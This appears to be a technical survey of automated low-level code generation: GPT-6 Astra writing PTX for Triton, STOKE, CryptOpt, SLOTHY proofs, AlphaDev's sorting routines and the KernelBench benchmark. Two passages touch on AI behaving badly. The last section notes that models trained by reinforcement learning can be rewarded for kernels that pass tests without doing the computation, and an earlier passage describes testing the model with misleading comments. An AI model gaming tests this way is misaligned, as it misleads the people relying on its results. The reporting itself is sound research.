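A compiler's back end turns a program into low-level instructions for a particular machine. In *AI as a Compiler*, published at the end of September 2026, Costa, Castes and colleagues tested whether a language model could do this job for Triton. Triton's compiler normally translates a kernel through several intermediate forms into PTX, NVIDIA's low-level instruction language. In their experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote the PTX directly from the Triton source. An evaluator assembled, tested and timed each candidate, and the model used the results to plan its next changes.

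Speedups over Triton 3.6.0 with autotuned settings ranged from 0.83× to 3.34×. The tests covered 12 common kernels on three generations of GPU, and ten kernels from recent papers on the newest of them, the B200. Simple operations such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, ran within about 1% of Triton's speed. Convolution ran at 1.17× to 2.23× Triton's speed. Multiplying matrices of 16-bit numbers was no faster than Triton on two of the GPUs and ran at 0.83× its speed on the H100.

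The largest gain came on BitDelta, a kernel that multiplies by weights of +1 or −1, each stored as a single bit. Triton's code unpacks each bit b, calculates 2b − 1, converts the result to a 16-bit number and places it in shared memory. GPT-6 Astra's version uses the stored bits to set the signs of existing 16-bit numbers, two at a time, and writes them directly to the memory that the matrix hardware reads.

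Some of the reported speedups are the best of several attempts. Over five runs on FlashAttention, a fast method for computing attention in language models, the speedup ranged from 1.08× to 1.37×, with a mean of 1.24×. The search is also expensive by compiler standards. It costs roughly $5 to $12 per kernel for convolution and matrix multiplication, though users pay this only once.

All the kernels had to pass random tests, with inputs chosen to provoke overflow and loss of precision and a tolerance for rounding. Costa and colleagues also tried requiring a proof of equivalence from Volta, the checker that Driscoll and colleagues built. Volta did not support many of the newest GPU instructions, so the model had to avoid them:

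| Kernel (B200, 16-bit numbers) | Speedup with tests only | Speedup with tests and proof |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.00× | 1.00× |
| Matrix times vector | 1.15× | 1.15× |
| Convolution | 1.35× | 0.77× |
| FlashAttention | 1.37× | 0.78× |
| Matrix times matrix | 1.03× | 0.24× |

A bad policy in MLGO can make a program larger or slower, but a mistake by GPT-6 Astra can make it incorrect. Because the model writes the code itself, Triton's compiler does not guarantee that the code is correct, and every new kernel needs its own check. The model did well when Costa and colleagues tried to mislead it. For example, when given a kernel named ReLU whose comments asked for a different function, it followed the code. Such results make errors seem less likely but do not rule them out.

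Costa and colleagues then extended Volta to cover more of the new instructions. The extended version verified the unrestricted code for 10 of the 12 common kernels and 6 of the 10 recent ones, treating floating-point numbers as exact real numbers. It did not verify the BitDelta kernel, which had the 3.34× speedup. Costa and colleagues do not claim that the extension is sound, so it might accept an incorrect program.

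## Random search with a proof of equivalence: STOKE and CryptOpt

A superoptimiser searches for a faster sequence of machine instructions that is equivalent to a given one. Most candidate sequences compute the wrong function, unlike FFTW plans, which are all correct, so a superoptimiser needs a reliable way to reject candidates. The first superoptimiser, from 1987, relied on tests and a final manual check. STOKE, from Stanford University, and the later CryptOpt replace the manual check with an automatic proof of equivalence that covers every input.

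### Trying every short program

*Superoptimizer* (Massalin, 1987) describes a program that takes a short machine-code routine and tries every possible replacement in order of length, starting with single instructions, until it finds one that computes the same function. No shorter program can then exist for the chosen set of instructions.

One example is the signum function, which returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. A compiler of the time used nine instructions, and clever programmers used six. The search found a program with four instructions and no conditional jumps. It relies on the carry flag, a single bit that an addition or subtraction sets when its result doesn't fit. The table shows how the carry and the result r change for three inputs.

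| Instruction | x = −5 | x = 0 | x = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double x, which moves its sign bit into the carry | carry = 1 | carry = 0 | carry = 0 |
| Set r to minus the carry | r = −1 | r = 0 | r = 0 |
| Negate the doubled x, which sets the carry unless x was 0 | carry = 1 | carry = 0 | carry = 1 |
| Set r to 2r plus the carry | r = −1 | r = 0 | r = 1 |

The first version of Massalin's superoptimizer compared programs as logical formulas. It checked about 40 candidates a second and could only find programs of up to three instructions. The next version ran each candidate on a few inputs instead, which raised the rate to 50,000 a second. For signum, it tried −1000, 0 and 456 first, because almost every wrong program fails on one of them. Massalin inspected the surviving programs by hand and had yet to find an incorrect one.

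Each extra instruction multiplies the number of possible sequences by the number of instructions available. Massalin's program skipped sequences that could not be part of a shortest program, but a 12-instruction result still took several hours. *Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2012) points out that these searches also used only 10 to 15 types of instruction, while 64-bit x86 processors have nearly 400. At a billion candidates a second, trying every sequence of 11 instructions from a set of 400 would take over a trillion years.

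### STOKE's random edits

Schkufza and colleagues gave up the guarantee of finding the best program in order to search among longer ones. STOKE keeps one candidate program with room for 50 instructions and repeatedly makes one of four random edits. About half the time, it changes an operand, such as the register that an instruction reads. Otherwise it changes an operation and keeps the operands, swaps two instructions, or replaces an instruction with a random one or with a blank, which shortens the program.

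STOKE then calculates the candidate's cost:

cost = number of wrong output bits + estimated running time

STOKE counts the wrong bits by running the candidate on 32 test inputs and comparing its outputs with those of the original program. It adds penalties for faults such as reading invalid memory. It estimates the running time by adding up the instructions' typical delays, because accurate timing would slow the search too much. At the end, it times only the best candidates on a real processor.

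A candidate with a lower cost always replaces the current one. If the cost rises by Δ, STOKE accepts the candidate with probability exp(−βΔ), where β = 0.1. For example, if an edit makes 12 more output bits wrong but shortens the estimated running time by 5 cycles, the cost rises by 7, and STOKE accepts the edit with probability exp(−0.7), or about 50%. If the cost rose by 40, the probability would be about 2%. Simulated annealing uses the same kind of rule.

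STOKE saves time by drawing its random number before running the tests. If the number is 0.5, it will accept a cost increase of up to 6.9, so it can stop testing a candidate as soon as the wrong bits push the increase past that limit. On one benchmark, this nearly tripled the number of candidates it could evaluate per second.

The cost function also gives credit for a correct value in the wrong register, with a penalty of only 3. Without this credit, a search on the same benchmark did little better than random guessing in the time available.

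### Tests first, then a solver

A candidate that passes 32 tests may still be wrong on other inputs. A solver can determine whether it is, but on these benchmarks it completed fewer than 100 checks a second, compared with almost 500,000 test runs a second. STOKE therefore calls the solver only when a candidate passes every test.

The solver looks for a starting state of the registers and memory that makes the two programs' outputs differ. If none exists, the candidate passes. If the solver finds one, STOKE adds it to the tests, so the search penalises the same mistake from then on.

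Suppose the original program returns 1 if a 64-bit number is a power of two and 0 otherwise. Only 64 of the 2^64 possible inputs are powers of two, so a candidate that always returns 0 would almost certainly pass 32 random tests. The solver would find a counterexample such as 8, where the correct answer is 1. Schkufza and colleagues report that STOKE needed few such counterexamples before the tests predicted correctness well.

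The solver could not handle two or more 64-bit multiplications modelled in full, so STOKE treats multiplication as an unknown function that gives equal outputs for equal inputs. Any equivalence the solver proves this way also holds for real multiplication, but the solver can miss equivalences that depend on facts such as a × b = b × a. A later version of STOKE gives the solver some extra rules.

### Results against compilers and experts

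Schkufza and colleagues gave STOKE code that LLVM had compiled without optimisation. Most of their benchmarks were small bit-manipulation routines from the book *Hacker's Delight*. STOKE usually matched the code that the GCC and Intel compilers produced at full optimisation, and in several cases beat it.

The best-known result is a routine for Montgomery multiplication, a way of multiplying modulo a large number that avoids slow divisions. The routine comes from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. It multiplies two 64-bit numbers to get a 128-bit product and then adds two more numbers. GCC's code splits each factor into 32-bit halves:

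(a·2^32 + b)(c·2^32 + d) = ac·2^64 + (ad + bc)·2^32 + bd

This takes four multiplications and several additions. An x86 processor can compute the full product with one instruction, and STOKE found a program that uses it. The program has 11 instructions, 16 fewer than GCC's, and runs 1.6× as fast. It is also slightly faster than the assembly that experts wrote for OpenSSL. Schkufza and colleagues believe no faster x86 program exists for this routine, but a random search cannot prove that.

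Small improvements to the compiled code would not lead to this program, because they would have to build the new method alongside the old one, making the program slower until the old one could be deleted at the end. STOKE therefore runs in two phases. The first starts from random instructions and minimises only the number of wrong bits, which can find a different algorithm. The second starts from correct programs and also minimises running time. Each phase had 30 minutes on a cluster of 40 dual-core machines. A later version needed 15 minutes on one eight-core machine.

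STOKE's first phase failed on three of the *Hacker's Delight* routines. One of them rounds a number up to the next power of two, so the correct output has a single 1 bit. A program that always returns 0 gets only that bit wrong in each test, and its good score misleads the search. On all three routines, the second phase could still improve the compiled code, and STOKE matched the compilers.

Another weakness of STOKE is that it chooses its edits with fixed probabilities. *Learning to superoptimize programs* (2016) replaced these with probabilities learned from data. AlphaDev later trained a policy to choose the instructions themselves.

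### Loops, memory and floating point

The 2012 version of STOKE can optimise only stretches of code that contain no loops. On a routine that doubles every number in a linked list, it improved the code inside the loop but still reloaded the list pointer from memory on every pass. GCC's code was faster because it loads the pointer once, before the loop. A 2013 extension handles loops by using test runs to find relations between the two programs that appear to hold on every pass. The solver then tries to prove that each pass preserves these relations. If it succeeds, the proof covers any number of passes, even though the relations came from a few runs.

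Memory also causes trouble because a pointer could refer to almost any address. STOKE's users have to specify which addresses are valid, and its solver assumes that the program accesses its stack, the memory for temporary values, only at fixed distances from the stack pointer. A 2015 extension, cSTOKE, can use rewrites that are correct only under certain conditions, such as two arrays not overlapping, if it can verify those conditions.

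For floating-point code, a 2014 extension of STOKE accepts outputs within a tolerance. It produced less precise versions of Intel's handwritten numerical routines that ran up to six times as fast as the originals. The solvers of the time could rarely prove a limit on the error, so the extension searches for inputs that make the error large. The largest error it finds may not be the largest possible, so users lose the guarantee STOKE gives for integer code.

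### CryptOpt: a checker with its own proof

Cryptography suits this kind of search because its arithmetic is exact and its core routines often have no loops or branches. *CryptOpt* (Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues, 2023) optimised multiplication and squaring modulo large primes, operations that elliptic-curve cryptography uses constantly. One such prime is 2^255 − 19, the basis of Curve25519, which helps secure web traffic. Numbers this large occupy several 64-bit words, so one multiplication can take hundreds of instructions.

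CryptOpt begins with a correct but arbitrary program. It then makes random edits, each of which either moves an operation to another valid position or implements it with different instructions. After each edit, it times the old and new programs on the actual processor and keeps the new one unless it is slower. The search starts with 20 random programs, tries 1,000 edits on each, then tries another 180,000 on the most promising one.

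These edits are meant to preserve the program's result, so CryptOpt spends no time on incorrect programs and can handle much longer programs than STOKE can. Kuepper and colleagues illustrate the edits on a small program that computes Z² + (Y + Z)·X + Z. Additions on an x86 processor usually leave their carry in the same flag, so a later addition can overwrite a carry that the program still needs. The initial program uses extra instructions to save two carries elsewhere. Moving one addition earlier lets the program use the first carry immediately, and it then doesn't need to save either carry. Together with a simpler instruction for another addition, this cuts the program from 17 instructions to 11.

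A bug in the optimiser could still produce a wrong program, so CryptOpt checks the final result. The checker works through the original and optimised programs using symbols instead of numbers and records a formula for each value. It rewrites the formulas into a standard form, which turns a + (b + c) and (c + a) + b into the same expression. If every output has the same standard form in both programs, the programs are equivalent. The checker can reject a correct program if the checker lacks the necessary rewriting rule.

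Kuepper and colleagues used Coq, a tool for writing and checking mathematical proofs, to prove that any program that passes this check is equivalent to the original. They linked the checker to Fiat Cryptography, an existing system that turns a short mathematical description of the arithmetic into simple code and has its own Coq proof. The combined theorem covers every step from that description to the final assembly code. It holds however CryptOpt found the program, so nobody has to trust the random search.

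Checking a Curve25519 multiplication took 0.29 seconds on average. The slowest routine, for a scheme called SIKEp434, took just over five minutes.

### CryptOpt's speedups

The table gives speedups averaged across ten AMD and Intel processors. The baseline is Fiat Cryptography's C code, compiled with Clang or GCC at the highest optimisation level.

| Arithmetic for | Over GCC, multiply | Over GCC, square | Over Clang, multiply | Over Clang, square |
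|---|---|---|---|---|
| secp256k1 (Bitcoin) | 2.62× | 2.54× | 1.80× | 1.71× |
| P-256 | 2.61× | 2.59× | 1.70× | 1.63× |
| P-224 | 2.52× | 2.56× | 1.54× | 1.40× |
| P-384 | 2.49× | 2.51× | 1.45× | 1.37× |
| SIKEp434 | 2.43× | 2.39× | 1.70× | 1.73× |
| Poly1305 | 1.22× | 1.26× | 1.12× | 1.11× |
| Curve25519 | 1.16× | 1.17× | 1.25× | 1.18× |
| Curve448 | 0.98× | 1.05× | 1.19× | 1.07× |
| P-521 | 0.97× | 1.03× | 1.30× | 1.35× |

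The gains are modest for Curve25519 and Poly1305, whose values fit in the processor's registers, and for P-521 and Curve448, where multiplication takes over 500 instructions. Kuepper and colleagues suspect that a single edit to such a long program changes its running time too little to measure reliably, leaving the search without guidance.

CryptOpt loses most of its advantage when compared with handwritten code. In a benchmark of complete operations on the Bitcoin curve, the verified CryptOpt version took 527,000 processor cycles on average, compared with 547,000 for the Bitcoin library's own assembly and 530,000 for its C version. For Curve25519, CryptOpt's code made one of OpenSSL's handwritten versions about 1% faster and another about 1% slower.

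Results also differed by processor. CryptOpt's code was the fastest for both curves on the newest Intel chips tested, the 11th-, 12th- and 13th-generation Core, where it beat even handwritten code with vector instructions. Kuepper and colleagues expect experts to catch up once they tune their code for these chips. CryptOpt can adapt to a new chip without manual tuning, but optimising and checking all 18 routines takes 20 to 40 hours.

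STOKE's first phase ran for more than three days on the same routines without finding a correct program. Its second phase gave a usable result for only one routine, squaring for the Bitcoin curve, and CryptOpt's version of that routine was much faster. The routines are far longer than the ones STOKE was built for.

### Proofs for post-quantum code

Amazon Web Services (AWS) divides the work similarly for its cryptographic library, AWS-LC. SLOTHY, a superoptimiser, uses a constraint solver to reorder instructions and reassign registers for a particular processor. Developers can therefore keep a readable version of their assembly code and use SLOTHY to generate the fast one. A proof in HOL Light, another tool for checking mathematical proofs, then establishes that the fast version is correct.

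The approach was first used on elliptic curves. According to SLOTHY's documentation, AWS-LC includes a SLOTHY-optimised and formally verified version of X25519, the key exchange based on Curve25519. For several other curves, the developers check SLOTHY's output with automated equivalence proofs in HOL Light.

They have since moved on to post-quantum cryptography, which aims to resist attacks by quantum computers. Amazon says this work began in 2024, when it joined an industry alliance and helped launch mlkem-native, an open-source implementation of the ML-KEM key-exchange standard. Separately, Abdulrahman, Kannwischer and Lim, in *Enabling Microarchitectural Agility* (2025), used SLOTHY to adapt code for ML-KEM and the signature standard ML-DSA from the Cortex-M4, a small Arm processor, to the newer M7.

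*AWS-LC Deploying Formally Verified PQ Crypto at Scale* (Kostic, 2026) reports that mlkem-native was part of AWS-LC's 2025–2026 validation cycle under FIPS, the US government's security standards. In May 2026, Kostic and Chapman counted 36 HOL Light proofs for ML-KEM and 27 for ML-DSA (*Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography at Scale*). The proofs cover correctness, memory safety and constant-time execution, which guards against timing leaks.

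In its summary of the same talk, Amazon Web Services reports speedups of 2.08× to 2.78× on its Graviton processors and 1.5× to 2.0× on x86 over previous implementations. These figures compare whole implementations, so they don't measure the contribution of SLOTHY, which optimised only the code for Arm processors such as Graviton.

Writing the proofs can take more work than writing the code. In ML-KEM, people wrote 2,800 lines of proof by hand for a 150-line assembly routine that samples random numbers. For ML-DSA, the team gave Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6 the corresponding ML-KEM code and proof and asked it to draft the new proof. With human guidance, the sampling proof took a week. HOL Light checks every step, so a mistake in a draft should make the proof fail. People still have to check that the theorem states what they want.

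### What a proof leaves to trust

Three questions that Kostic and Chapman raise about the proofs they discuss also apply to STOKE and CryptOpt: whether the specifications match the requirements, whether the formal models match the real systems, and whether the proof tools are sound.

STOKE's specification is the original machine code, including any bugs. CryptOpt starts from a mathematical description, but its theorem covers only one arithmetic routine and assumes that the rest of the program supplies valid memory addresses and inputs in the permitted range. In AWS-LC, the HOL Light proofs cover assembly code. Kostic says the proofs for the surrounding C code establish memory and type safety, but they establish correct results only in some cases. A cryptographic scheme can also be insecure even when its arithmetic is correct. Cryptographers broke SIKE in 2022, so even flawless code for SIKEp434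 would no longer protect messages.

Every proof about machine code also depends on a model of what each instruction does. If an instruction sets a flag in the model but not on the real processor, the proof may not hold for that processor. Tests on real hardware can reveal such errors because they don't rely on the model.

The proof tools could also have bugs. STOKE's users have to trust a large solver and the code that translates instructions into formulas. CryptOpt's checker has been proved correct in Coq, so its users need to trust Coq rather than the checker's own rewriting rules.

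CryptOpt's theorem does not rule out timing leaks, because two programs can give identical outputs and still reveal different secrets through their running times. If a program takes a different branch when a bit of the secret key is 1, an attacker may be able to work out that bit from the running time. Kuepper and colleagues argue separately that the code it generates is safe, since the original has no branches or memory addresses that depend on secrets and CryptOpt's edits never add any. The HOL Light proofs for ML-KEM and ML-DSA do cover constant-time execution. Such proofs typically show only that secrets don't affect branches or memory addresses, so a processor that multiplies some numbers faster than others could still leak information.

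## Reinforcement learning writes a sorting routine: AlphaDev

AlphaDev is a reinforcement-learning system from Google DeepMind that writes short machine-code routines one instruction at a time. Its best-known routines sort three, four or five numbers, and LLVM's C++ library has adopted versions of them. At most a few hundred tests cover every possible input to these routines, so, unlike the programs that STOKE finds, they can be checked without a solver.

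Such tiny sorts matter because a library usually sorts a long array by splitting it into shorter and shorter pieces, then sorting the shortest with a special routine. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues estimate in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (2023) that programs call these routines trillions of times a day.

### Programming as a game

AlphaDev treats programming as a single-player game. The state is the program so far, plus the contents of the registers and memory after running it on a set of test inputs. Each action appends one instruction, which can copy a value, compare two values, copy a value only if the last comparison had a certain result (a conditional move), or jump to another part of the program. The reward rises with the number of correct outputs and falls with the program's length or measured running time.

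The developers ruled out some pointless or illegal actions by hand, such as two comparisons in a row. The game is still hard, because one wrong instruction can ruin the whole program.

A neural network reads the state and gives each possible next instruction a probability. It also predicts how correct and how fast the finished program will be. AlphaDev uses these outputs to guide a tree search, the method that AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind system, used for chess and Go. Before it commits to an instruction, it simulates many ways of continuing the program. At each step of a simulation, it picks the instruction a with the highest value of

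Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

This is the simplest form of AlphaZero's rule. Q(a) is the average value of the continuations tried after a, P(a) is the probability the network assigns to a, N(a) is how many times the search has tried a, N is the total number of tries from this state, and c sets how much the search explores.

Suppose c = 1 and N = 100. An instruction with Q = 0.5 and P = 0.6 that the search has tried 79 times scores 0.5 + 0.6 × 10/80 = 0.575. Another with Q = 0.4 and P = 0.1 that it has tried only four times scores 0.4 + 0.1 × 10/5 = 0.6, so the search tries the second one next, even though its Q is lower.

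The more often the search tries an instruction, the more likely AlphaDev is to add it to the real program. The trainer then adjusts the network so that its probabilities match how often the search tried each instruction, which gives the next search better initial guesses. Training took up to two days on a large cluster of Google's AI chips. Because the network predicts speed, AlphaDev had to time fewer than 0.002% of the programs it generated.

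### Saving one instruction in seventeen steps

The usual way to sort a few numbers quickly is a sorting network, a fixed series of steps that each compare two values and swap them if they are in the wrong order. On an x86 processor, each step takes four instructions: a copy to a spare register, a comparison and two conditional moves. Sorting three numbers takes three such steps, plus three instructions to load the numbers from memory and three to store them, for a total of 18 instructions.

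AlphaDev found programs with 17 instructions. The table traces one that Mankowitz and colleagues published, with its four registers renamed w, x, y and z. The inputs are A, B and C, and the last column shows what happens when they are 5, 9 and 2.

| | Instruction | Result for any input | For 5, 9, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Load B into w | w = B | 9 |
| 2 | Load C into x | x = C | 2 |
| 3 | Load C into y | y = C | 2 |
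| 4 | Compare y with w | | y is smaller |
| 5 | If y was not smaller, copy w to x | x = min(B, C) | 2 |
| 6 | If y was smaller, copy w to y | y = max(B, C) | 9 |
| 7 | Copy y to w | w = max(B, C) | 9 |
| 8 | Load A into z | z = A | 5 |
| 9 | Compare w with z | | w is larger |
| 10 | If w was not smaller, copy z to w | w = min(A, max(B, C)) | 5 |
| 11 | If w was smaller, copy z to y | y = largest | 9 |
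| 12 | Store y in third place | | 9 |
| 13 | Compare z with x | | z is larger |
| 14 | If z was not larger, copy x to w | w = middle | 5 |
| 15 | If z was larger, copy x to z | z = smallest | 2 |
| 16 | Store w in second place | | 5 |
| 17 | Store z in first place | | 2 |

The saving comes from instructions 13 to 15, which replace the third swap and need no copy. A sorting network would compare x with w here and would need a spare copy of w, because a conditional move might overwrite it. AlphaDev's program compares x with A, which is still in z. If A is no larger than x, A is the smallest number and x is the middle one. Otherwise x is the smallest, and w already holds the middle one.

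Mankowitz and colleagues call this the "swap move". A similar trick, the "copy move", saves an instruction in a sorting network for eight numbers. One step in that network computes max(B, min(A, C, D)), but earlier steps guarantee that D is at least min(A, C), so the program can ignore D.

AlphaDev also wrote routines that accept inputs of any length up to a maximum. The human baseline for these routines checks the input's length and calls the matching sorting network. The speedups below come from separate training runs that rewarded measured speed instead of short code.

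| Routine | Instructions, human | Instructions, AlphaDev | Speedup when trained for speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 3 numbers | 18 | 17 | – |
| Exactly 4 | 28 | 28 | – |
| Exactly 5 | 46 | 42 | – |
| Up to 3 | 33 | 21 | 1.04× |
| Up to 4 | 66 | 37 | 1.06× |
| Up to 5 | 115 | 63 | 1.06× |

### What LLVM gained

Only the routines for exactly three, four and five numbers went into LLVM's C++ library. DeepMind's engineers translated the machine code into equivalent C++. For five numbers, they used a 43-instruction program because it produced more efficient C++ than the 42-instruction one. The new routines were the first change to these parts of the library in over a decade.

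The baseline for the next table is the library's previous code. The first three columns are for 32-bit whole numbers.

| Array length | Intel Skylake | ARMv8 | AMD Zen 2 | Skylake, floating point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.2× | 2.0× | 2.5× | 2.5× |
| 4 | 2.8× | 2.4× | 3.3× | 3.2× |
| 5 | 3.4× | 2.6× | 3.3× | 3.5× |
| 16 | 1.10× | 1.05× | 1.03× | 0.98× |
| 1,024 | 1.03× | 1.03× | 1.01× | 1.00× |
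| 262,144 | 1.01× | 1.02× | No clear change | 0.99× |

Most of the work in sorting a long array happens outside these routines, so the gain shrinks to 2% or less. Sorting floating-point numbers on Skylake became slightly slower.

The large gains on short arrays come mainly from removing branches (conditional jumps), not from shortening the programs. AlphaDev's routine for four numbers has as many instructions as the human sorting network, yet the library's four-number sort became 2.4 to 3.3 times as fast. The patch is titled "Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5". A processor predicts which way a branch will go and loses time when the prediction is wrong, and conditional moves avoid the need to predict. Mankowitz and colleagues credit both the branchless code and the swap move, but the branchless approach was not new. *Applying Sorting Networks to Synthesize Optimized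 Sorting Libraries* (Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues, 2015) had already reported significant speedups from using branchless sorting networks inside quicksort.

### Why thirteen tests are enough

Three 32-bit numbers have about 8 × 10^28 possible combinations, far too many to test. But AlphaDev's fixed-length sorting programs only copy values and compare them with each other, so a program that sorts one input also sorts any other input whose values are in the same relative order. For example, 5, 9, 2 and 40, 700, 3 both have the middle value first, the largest second and the smallest last. Every comparison therefore has the same result for both inputs, every conditional move does the same thing, and the values end up in the same places.

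One test for each relative order is therefore enough. Three numbers have six orders without ties and six in which exactly two numbers are equal, since there are three possible pairs and each can be smaller or larger than the remaining number. With the case where all three are equal, that makes 13. For n numbers, the total is

Σ_k k! · S(n, k)

where k runs from 1 to n and S(n, k) is the number of ways to divide n items into k groups. This gives 75 orders for four numbers, 541 for five and 4,683 for six.

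Tests of a sorting routine should include inputs with equal values. Suppose part of a program is meant to put the smaller of x and y into t. It copies z to t, then copies x to t if x < y, and copies y to t if x > y. This works when x and y differ, but if they are equal, t still holds z.

Ordinary sorting networks need even fewer tests, because a network that sorts every list of zeros and ones also sorts every other list. For four numbers, 16 tests are enough. This rule fails for machine code, where comparing and moving are separate instructions and a program can move a value that it didn't just compare. Mankowitz and colleagues give a 26-instruction program that sorts all 16 lists of four zeros and ones but not the list 4, 3, 2, 1. They prove that the rule holds if each conditional move involves only values within the range of the last two compared. With this restriction, a variant of AlphaDev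 saved three instructions for six numbers, two for seven and one for eight.

The argument from relative order fails if a program does arithmetic on the values, compares them with a constant or uses them as memory addresses. For example, a program that swaps its first two outputs whenever the largest number exceeds 1,000 would pass all 13 tests if the tests used only the numbers 1 to 3. The argument also requires the values to have a consistent order. Floating-point numbers lack one if any of them is NaN ("not a number"), because NaN is not smaller than, larger than or equal to anything.

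A routine that sorts lists of varying length has to compare the length with constants. The length can take only a few values, so a tester can run every order, including ties, at every length, which takes 1 + 3 + 13 + 75 + 541 = 633 tests for up to five numbers. These tests are complete only if the program never compares the length with one of the numbers being sorted, because the result of such a comparison would depend on how large that number is. The tests should also check the memory just past the end of the list, which a faulty routine might change.

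Mankowitz and colleagues published exhaustive tests with both kinds of routine. The tests cover AlphaDev's machine code, but LLVM's users run code compiled from a C++ translation of it.

### Faster routines from people

Google DeepMind (2023) announced that AlphaDev's algorithms surpassed those that scientists and engineers had refined over decades. Within weeks, Neri (2023), in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, disputed this for sorting three numbers. Mankowitz and colleagues had written that a brute-force search proved no program shorter than 17 instructions exists. Neri gave a 14-instruction program that uses a loop and a 15-instruction program with no branches. The second program uses the results of three comparisons to look up each number's place in a small table. It does arithmetic only on those results, not on the numbers, so 13 tests would cover it too.

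Neri's programs use instructions outside AlphaDev's set. In *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, Ullrich and Hack (2025) searched programs made only of copies, comparisons and conditional moves, and confirmed that such programs need at least 17 instructions. The original claim was therefore too broad, but it seems to hold for the instructions AlphaDev could use.

Neri also wrote a plain C++ version, which he does not claim to have invented. It compiles to 18 instructions and ran 1.06 to 1.29 times as fast as AlphaDev's 17-instruction version, depending on the compiler and processor. In Ullrich and Hack's standalone measurements, however, it was slightly slower than AlphaDev's program.

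A shorter program is not always faster. Among correct programs, Mankowitz and colleagues found a correlation between program length and running time of at least 0.98 for fixed-length routines, which sort a set number of items. For variable-length routines, it was −0.02 for those that sort up to four items and −0.68 for up to five. On a programming contest problem, AlphaDev's 29-instruction program ran 1.13 times as fast as a 13-instruction human one because it replaced multiplications with additions and subtractions. AlphaDev can optimise measured time instead of program length, as it did for the contest problem and the variable-length routines. For the fixed-length routines it optimised program length, which does not distinguish between equally short programs.

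Those programs can differ a lot in speed. Ullrich and Hack found and timed 5,602 programs of minimum length for sorting three numbers. The fastest took 5.8 milliseconds on their benchmark and the slowest 10.9. AlphaDev's best took 6.7 and ranked 1,494th, while an ordinary C++ routine with three swaps took 6.6. The gaps were proportionally smaller inside quicksort, where the best program took 759 milliseconds, AlphaDev's 787 and the C++ routine 778.

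The choice of instructions made more difference. Modern processors have vector instructions that compute a minimum or maximum directly. Ullrich and Hack's best programs using these ran 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as their best programs using conditional moves. Even a standard sorting network written with minimum and maximum instructions was faster than every program they timed that used AlphaDev's instruction set. AlphaDev could not have found these programs because its developers had not given it those instructions.

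### Finding the programs without learning

Ullrich and Hack's search, which uses no neural network, starts with every order of n different numbers and tracks what a partial program does to all of them at once. For instance, comparing two of three numbers and swapping them if they are out of order reduces six possible arrangements to three. If two partial programs have the same effect, the search keeps only one. It also discards a program that has overwritten a number it still needs, or that has too few instructions left to sort one of the orders. In its fastest setting, it discards any program that leaves more arrangements than the best program one instruction shorter.

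| Numbers to sort | Ullrich and Hack's search | AlphaDev | Random search from a known network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 seconds | 6 minutes | 0.4 seconds |
| 4 | 2.4 seconds | 30 minutes | 0.6 seconds |
| 5 | 11 minutes | About 17.5 hours | About 6 hours |

Ullrich and Hack used a single consumer computer, and took the other times from DeepMind's published results on its cluster. The last column is for a random search in the style of STOKE, which Mankowitz and colleagues built for comparison. The search failed to find the shortest routines when it started from an empty program, but when it started from a good sorting network, it found routines as short as AlphaDev's with less computation. Mankowitz and colleagues object that starting from a good network is a large advantage. It is, but good networks for so few numbers were already available.

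Enumeration can also prove that no shorter program exists. With the riskiest pruning rule turned off, Ullrich and Hack's search took two weeks to rule out every 19-instruction program for sorting four numbers with one spare register, not counting loads and stores. The minimum is therefore 20, or 28 with four loads and four stores, which is the length of both AlphaDev's program and the human one. The search tested only inputs without ties, so some programs it accepted might fail on equal numbers. The lower bound still holds, because any correct program must also sort inputs without ties.

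For sorting five numbers, however, AlphaDev's shortest program has 32 instructions by this count, while enumeration found programs of about 33. The enumerative search also handles only programs without branches, and its pruning rules were designed for sorting.

Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp (2024), in *Minimizing Sorting Networks at the Sub-Comparator Level*, explain the instructions AlphaDev removed from routines for sorting up to eight numbers as cases of one general pattern. They expressed the question of whether a program can omit an instruction as a set of constraints on whole numbers, then used a constraint solver to shorten the best-known implementations of sorting networks for up to 128 numbers.

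### Where learning helped

The case for reinforcement learning is stronger for programs with branches, where length is a poor guide to speed. For routines that sort up to three, four and five numbers, AlphaDev found faster programs than the random search, even when that search started from a near-optimal program. AlphaDev examined at most 12 million programs, compared with as many as 31 trillion for the random search.

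Its routine for up to four numbers also has a different structure from the human one. The human version checks the length and then runs a separate network for two, three or four numbers. AlphaDev's version sorts the first three numbers whenever there are at least three. If there is a fourth, it then inserts that number with a routine that is simpler because the other three are already in order.

Among the routines that AlphaDev optimised for measured time, the largest speedup was in a decoder for Google's Protocol Buffers format rather than in a sorting routine. The format stores small whole numbers in fewer bytes than large ones, and one bit of each byte signals whether another byte follows. AlphaDev's decoder ran about three times as fast as the human version on single values. One of its tricks is to test and clear the signalling bit with a single addition.

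The check on the decoder was much weaker. Mankowitz and colleagues rewarded AlphaDev for decoding 80 inputs that cover common uses. The decoder does arithmetic on its input, so the argument from relative order can't show that a program that passes those 80 tests is correct on other inputs. An exhaustive test might be practical, since the human version reads five bytes, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. At a billion tests a second, that would take about 18 minutes.

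## Language models trained by reinforcement learning to write GPU kernels

AlphaDev learned each routine from scratch, one instruction at a time, whereas a language model can already write programs. Reinforcement learning on many different kernels can make it better at writing kernels it hasn't seen. Several groups have trained models this way since 2025. Their evaluators test each kernel on a few random inputs, and the resulting score determines how the model's weights change. If a kernel passes without performing the required computation, training makes the model more likely to write similar kernels.

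### KernelBench

Most of these groups measure progress on the same benchmark. Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *KernelBench*, collected 250 programs written in PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks. A language model has to replace PyTorch's operations with faster kernels. The tasks come in three levels:

- Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as a matrix multiplication or a convolution.
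- Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations, such as a convolution followed by an addition and ReLU.
- Level 3 has 50 complete networks, such as MobileNet, which classifies images.

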